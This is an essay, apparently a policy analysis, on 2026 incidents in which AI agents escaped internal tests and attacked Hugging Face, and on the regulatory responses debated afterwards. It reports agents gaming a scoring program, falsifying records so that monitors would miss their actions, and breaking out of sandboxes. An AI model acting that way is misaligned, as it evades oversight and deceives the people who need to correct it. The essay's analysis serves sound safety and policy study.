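The evidence about pressure is mixed. Financiarul's summary of the Fortune article describes an industry in which security checks compete with launch dates, and OpenAI restarted the tests only two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. But OpenAI paused its long-running model when staff saw it misbehave, and the model behind most of the July attack had no launch date because OpenAI never planned to sell it. We would also expect people to restart the tests if they believed they had fixed the problem.

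Pressure can also cause ignorance. A company in a hurry may put little effort into passing warnings between teams, so people who would have stopped a test never learn of the reason to stop it. In that case a new reporting rule would help for a while, but people might stop following it if the hurry continued.

Recklessness, in the legal sense, is harder still to establish, because it depends on what individuals were aware of. By 7 July, people at OpenAI knew that agents had escaped, but perhaps no single person knew about all of the May episode, the June alert and the long-running model. Staff may also have come to accept small escapes and cheating as normal in training, much as NASA did with O-ring damage. California could still argue that a company is negligent if it splits its knowledge among so many people, whatever each of them believed.

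### What developers can't yet measure

Some of the ignorance would remain even if every company set up its tests perfectly. OpenAI conceded in its 20 July post that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is Downer's point about relevance. The ExploitGym tests measured what each agent could do alone, on the assumption that the agents would stay separate. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents working together did things none of them could have done alone.

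One difficulty with testing is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, so its developer can't tell how it would behave elsewhere. Many of the July agents wrote at length about how the scoring program worked and how to make their work look legitimate to it, which shows that a model's expectations about how it will be marked can strongly affect what it does. They aren't an example of a model behaving well because it is being tested, since they behaved badly in what they recognised as a test.

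Developers partly get round this by reading a model's written reasoning. That worked well in this case, at least after the fact, because the agents wrote very openly about trying to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues still couldn't always tell what a passage meant. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

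They also found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it did, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings may concern different copies of the record. A monitor that reads a falsified copy may miss the actions it is meant to catch.

A test also stops measuring progress once a model has solved every task that can be solved. If all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are impossible, the highest score a model can get without cheating is 700 out of 898, or 78 per cent. If some of them are only very hard, the test can still show progress beyond that score. It can be hard to establish that a software flaw can't be exploited, so a developer may not know whether a score of 78 per cent reflects the limits of the model or of the test.

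Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something forbidden in 8 per cent of its runs, somebody who tries only ten runs has a 43 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, even a test of 100 runs will miss it 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. At a rate of one in 1,000, 20,000 agents would produce about 20 cases. A company can therefore encounter a danger for the first time at full scale.

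The rate also depends on the setting. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software of its public products. This is encouraging for customers, but a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another, and nobody can reliably predict the rate in a new setting.

These are gaps in what anybody knows, and research might fill them. But somebody could have closed an open internet connection or read an unread warning the same day. Collective ignorance doesn't excuse these ordinary mistakes. If nobody can show that an agent won't try to escape, its developer has even more reason to check for ways out and monitor what it does.

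### Who has investigated

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read the agents' unedited reasoning, so theirs is the best available account of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI set the scope of their review, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May warnings, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Nobody independent has therefore published an examination of why staff let the tests continue, which matters most for deciding whether the cause was ignorance, incentives or recklessness.

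OpenAI could also remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report by Wijk and colleagues. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates crashes. METR has since asked for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data.

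The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. It says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because the attack came from an internal test of a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A rule that applies only when a company launches a product would not have covered that test. In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

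OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem all the major AI companies have found. It points to its technical report, the outside investigation and the organisations it has notified. California says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's report says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation.

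No court has tested California's allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain the messages that staff exchanged on 27 June and between 5 and 7 July. They would show who knew about the earlier escapes, whether anyone mentioned a deadline, and whether anyone argued for keeping the tests switched off.

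## Whether and how to pursue advanced AI

Companies and governments have to decide how to go on developing AI before any court rules on what caused the incidents of 2026. They disagree partly because some worry most that nobody understands the systems, others that competition makes companies careless, and others that a rival country will build the most powerful AI first.

### The evidence dilemma

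The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive while society is still unprotected. The microbe's developers faced a similar choice, but they had a reliable estimate of the risk.

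Some American politicians have chosen to wait for more evidence of risk before regulating advanced AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Several members of Congress opposed it because they saw little scientific evidence that the models it covered could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But the bill was meant for future models, which could not yet have harmed anyone.

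The dilemma assumes that evidence builds up while governments wait. This evidence is useful only if it arrives before the worst harm does, which is more likely if small incidents are much more common than catastrophes. If both happen at random and small incidents are 20 times as common, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the two are equally common, it is 50 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face was a small incident that gave everyone a warning, but an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning.

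Somebody also has to collect the evidence. A law that requires companies to report incidents, or protects employees who speak out, produces evidence whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Governments can therefore avoid part of the dilemma by starting with such measures. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for starting now to build governments' ability to oversee AI. It argues that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments will inevitably need some oversight of it.

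### Treating AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best answer to uncertainty is *resilience*, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. They worry most about people using AI to exploit, deceive or attack one another, and they call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk.

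Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of an AI catastrophe may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anybody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe today, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

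Their confidence rests on how organisations adopt technology. Before a company lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to do well at less important ones. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it robbed the shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore fund better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids, and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on publishing models. The methods for building AI are already widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

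The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, which justifies stopping companies from selling some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such controls would punish companies for what criminals might do and would have to become stricter as cheaper models caught up. They compare the controls to American restrictions on encryption software, which the government defended as a way to stop criminals from hiding their messages. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

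But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and no customer had adopted the system yet, so gradual adoption could not have stopped them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and the same is true of an agent that escapes from its developer. They could reply that Hugging Face recovered quickly, which is what resilience is supposed to make possible. That is a good reply for an attack of that size, but not for harm that nobody can repair.

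Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that do little damage if they turn out to be wrong about AI. Most of their proposals meet this test, but promoting open models, which anyone can download and run, may not. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a developer can't take back a model once people have copied it, so a change of course may come too late.

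They also admit that American governments have been bad at the slow, cooperative work that resilience requires. That weakens their comparison with nonproliferation, because both policies depend on governments doing something difficult. Their argument also doesn't apply to many other laws, including those against present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in Jotwell points out.

### Stopping before anyone builds it

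Yudkowsky and Soares think the ignorance is much deeper. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train an AI system rather than write its rules, so nobody knows what goals it will end up with. They also argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, which a superhuman AI could take from people. They think such an AI would also resist correction.

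Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for stopping on the claim that people would get only one attempt at building superhuman AI. If the first one has the wrong goals, there may be nobody left to correct the second. They therefore want an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

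Some American politicians also want a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

One objection is that developers can practise on weaker systems, since each generation of models reveals new faults that they can learn to correct before the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method that works on a system weaker than its makers may fail on one that can outwit them. The collapses of the Dee and Tacoma Narrows bridges give this answer some support, because the engineers had trusted methods that worked on smaller or sturdier bridges. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter, because people regained control each time.

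A halt would also be hard to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors can track. Advanced chips may come closest, because very few companies can make them, but better methods keep reducing the number a given model needs. The treaty would therefore have to become stricter over time, as its critics predict.

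Even a treaty that worked would delay cures for diseases. If catastrophe is nearly certain without a halt, the harm from this delay is small by comparison. If the chance of catastrophe is very low and people could recover from most failures, the delay may not be justified. The case for a treaty therefore depends heavily on whether people would get a second attempt, and that is the hardest claim to test safely.

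### Slowing down together

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the main obstacle to safety is competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) had already blamed competition and externalities for AI companies spending too little on safety. A public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also calls for coordination to slow the race.

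Amodei used to see little point in a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so researchers could learn little about such faults by studying them. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. In the microbe example, this would correspond to a higher chance of learning the truth by waiting.

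Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (*recursive self-improvement*) and because a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with China. A company is more likely to slow down if evaluators can confirm that its rivals are slowing down too.

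In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Gupta describes them in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a powerful model, and the government could block a model that failed its tests. Evaluators would have access to each company, and no company could move to a more capable model without meeting matching safety standards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one.

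Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each generation of AI builds the next, and that nothing happens during the wait. The number of generations in a year is then:

| Time needed to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

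A 90-day wait between AI models matters little while development is slow, but it allows at most about four generations a year however fast AI becomes. A company could keep working with its previous model during the wait, though, and the rule doesn't limit how much each new model improves on the last.

Many people distrust these proposals because of who is making them. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that hold everyone back equally. Amodei answers that he wants binding laws, with states free to make stricter ones and courts still able to award damages. His interest is a good reason to check the plan's details, but it doesn't show that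 the plan is wrong.

A different objection is that the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that companies could produce risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he believes powerful AI can be made safe at the pace he proposes. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice in time, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to share his doubt.

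### The White House and the race with China

President Trump refused to slow down AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, the worst danger is that China builds the most powerful AI first. The argument holds only if a small lead brings a large and lasting advantage, and if China would continue at full speed even if the United States slowed down.

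If a small lead is worth so much, the race will usually be more dangerous, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The value of a lead is therefore a reason to expect carelessness as well as a reason to go fast. A supporter of the administration can reply that losing to China would be worse than the added risk. Amodei partly agrees, which is why he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

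China's state-run *Global Times* described his plan as an attempt to hold China back. But the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which shows they can cooperate on a narrow issue.

How much the United States can slow AI development without falling behind depends on the size of its lead, which people dispute. Alberto and Mowshowitz both think the lead is large, while Kapoor and Narayanan think rival countries can match the best models within months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead, but nearly half of a three-month one.

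Instead of a law, the administration chose a voluntary accord. Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. On 3 December they agreed on dates with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

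- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it plans to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These steps could reduce local ignorance. A board that had to review safety might have learned in June about the escapes that OpenAI's teams had seen in May. The accord does less to improve incentives, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring the findings. But all six companies have made the same promises, so none should fall far behind by keeping them.

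The administration can fairly say that the companies signed the voluntary accord within weeks, while a law might have taken years. Amodei made a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. A voluntary accord can also become a first draft of a law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make this one binding.

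### Whether states already have a duty to act

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that if AI might cause human extinction, states have a duty to regulate it, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. They claim that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law, and they combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

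The argument requires only a realistic threat of irreversible harm, not a high probability of it. Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who give such warnings don't claim a high probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Lawyers also disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle legally requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. If the duty exists, it rules out doing nothing but doesn't specify whether a state should require audits, a 90-day wait or a halt. A government that thinks delay would let a hostile state build AI first could claim that going fast protects life. No international court can easily force the United States or China to change course. The argument may be more useful in countries whose own courts enforce the right to life, where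 citizens could at least make a government explain what it has done about the risk.

### What the pauses achieved

AI companies' decisions in 2026 are some of the best evidence about whether the risk from advanced AI comes from ignorance, poor incentives or recklessness. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. In February the company dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

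This supports the view that competition is a large part of the problem. If Anthropic lacked only knowledge, it would have no reason to make its decision depend on how close its rivals were. A critic could call the change reckless, since the company continued to warn of grave dangers. Anthropic could answer that stopping alone would let somebody less careful take the lead, but the example of the fifth company showed the weaknesses of that argument.

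Yet both leading companies later slowed down without any law requiring it:

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
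| September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release did not go ahead | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, into January | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI announced its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and promised more secure research systems, wider monitoring of its models' reasoning and more alignment research. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was also moving resources towards safety. But in September, a research model used an ordinary configuration error to reach the internet, so the first pause may have added some protection, but not enough to prevent this.

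OpenAI used the September pause to look for such gaps. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unreported software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. Some of these weaknesses let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed them before resuming training, and that it found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

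One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that many websites use, could have let attackers run their own programs on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anybody knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new version. The pause therefore produced knowledge that protected people outside OpenAI.

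This knowledge was mostly about how agents escape, though. Eleven days is a short time to learn why models try to escape or how to train them not to. OpenAI could also have run the same tests before July, without a pause, if it had thought them urgent enough. Outsiders can't be sure that the repairs work, either. In October, METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

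The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of how the model behaved in internal tests. But cancelling a release doesn't protect anyone from a model that is being tested internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A suggestion by Musk has the same problem. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

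*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's delay in November was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. No incident prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the abilities of later ones. Training will not start until January, so it is too early to know what the company will learn from the delay.

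The delay didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement according to one report, and 9 per cent according to another. One day's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster. A company may be able to withstand a short delay that improves its reputation, but not a long one.

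The pauses changed incentives very little, because no company had to match them. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators had more effect, since his rival Altman made the same promise soon afterwards. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. This may well work for practices that attract staff and cost little, but it is less likely to work for a delay that makes a company lose its lead.

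### Which remedies fit which causes

*Staged release* means giving a new model to a few users before everyone else. It helps with collective ignorance, because the first users may find dangers that the developer's tests missed. It can also let defenders use a model that finds software flaws to repair them before criminals get similar tools, as an article in Lawfare recommends. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some early testing for this reason, although they oppose most restrictions. But staged release doesn't help if an agent escapes during development, and it works badly if a model becomes dangerous only when millions of people use it.

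*Outside evaluators* are the most direct remedy for local and wilful ignorance. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found show that outsiders can discover what a company has missed. However, Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also can't stop a reckless company unless they can publish what they find or a regulator will act on it.

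Liability addresses poor incentives. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation. In Shavell's model, this kind of rule encourages care even in some firms that couldn't pay for all the harm. But a victim of a cyberattack may not be able to prove which company's model the attacker used, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

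*Licensing* lets somebody other than the developer refuse permission, so it is the natural remedy for recklessness. Lawfare compares AI with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies. It approved Boeing's early 737s, but the tests behind that approval missed the problem with the glue. An AI regulator would have far less experience, so its approval would be weaker evidence of safety. A licence would have to cover training and internal use as well as products. And if only large companies can afford licences, there will be less competition and more power in a few hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

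A *conditional halt* stops development until companies meet a stated standard. If it binds every competitor, it removes much of the pressure to cut corners. It also gives companies a strong reason to do the research that would let them continue. Amodei's last principle is a halt of this kind, though he prefers to call it pacing. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also need such a standard if it were ever to end.

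The standard for ending a halt is hard to write. Governments could already require a company to show that it has closed known ways out of its sandboxes and that its monitors can shut down a run automatically. But nobody yet knows how to build a reliable test of whether a model would behave well once it could resist correction. A halt might end too early if companies only had to pass today's tests, and might never end if they had to prove safety.
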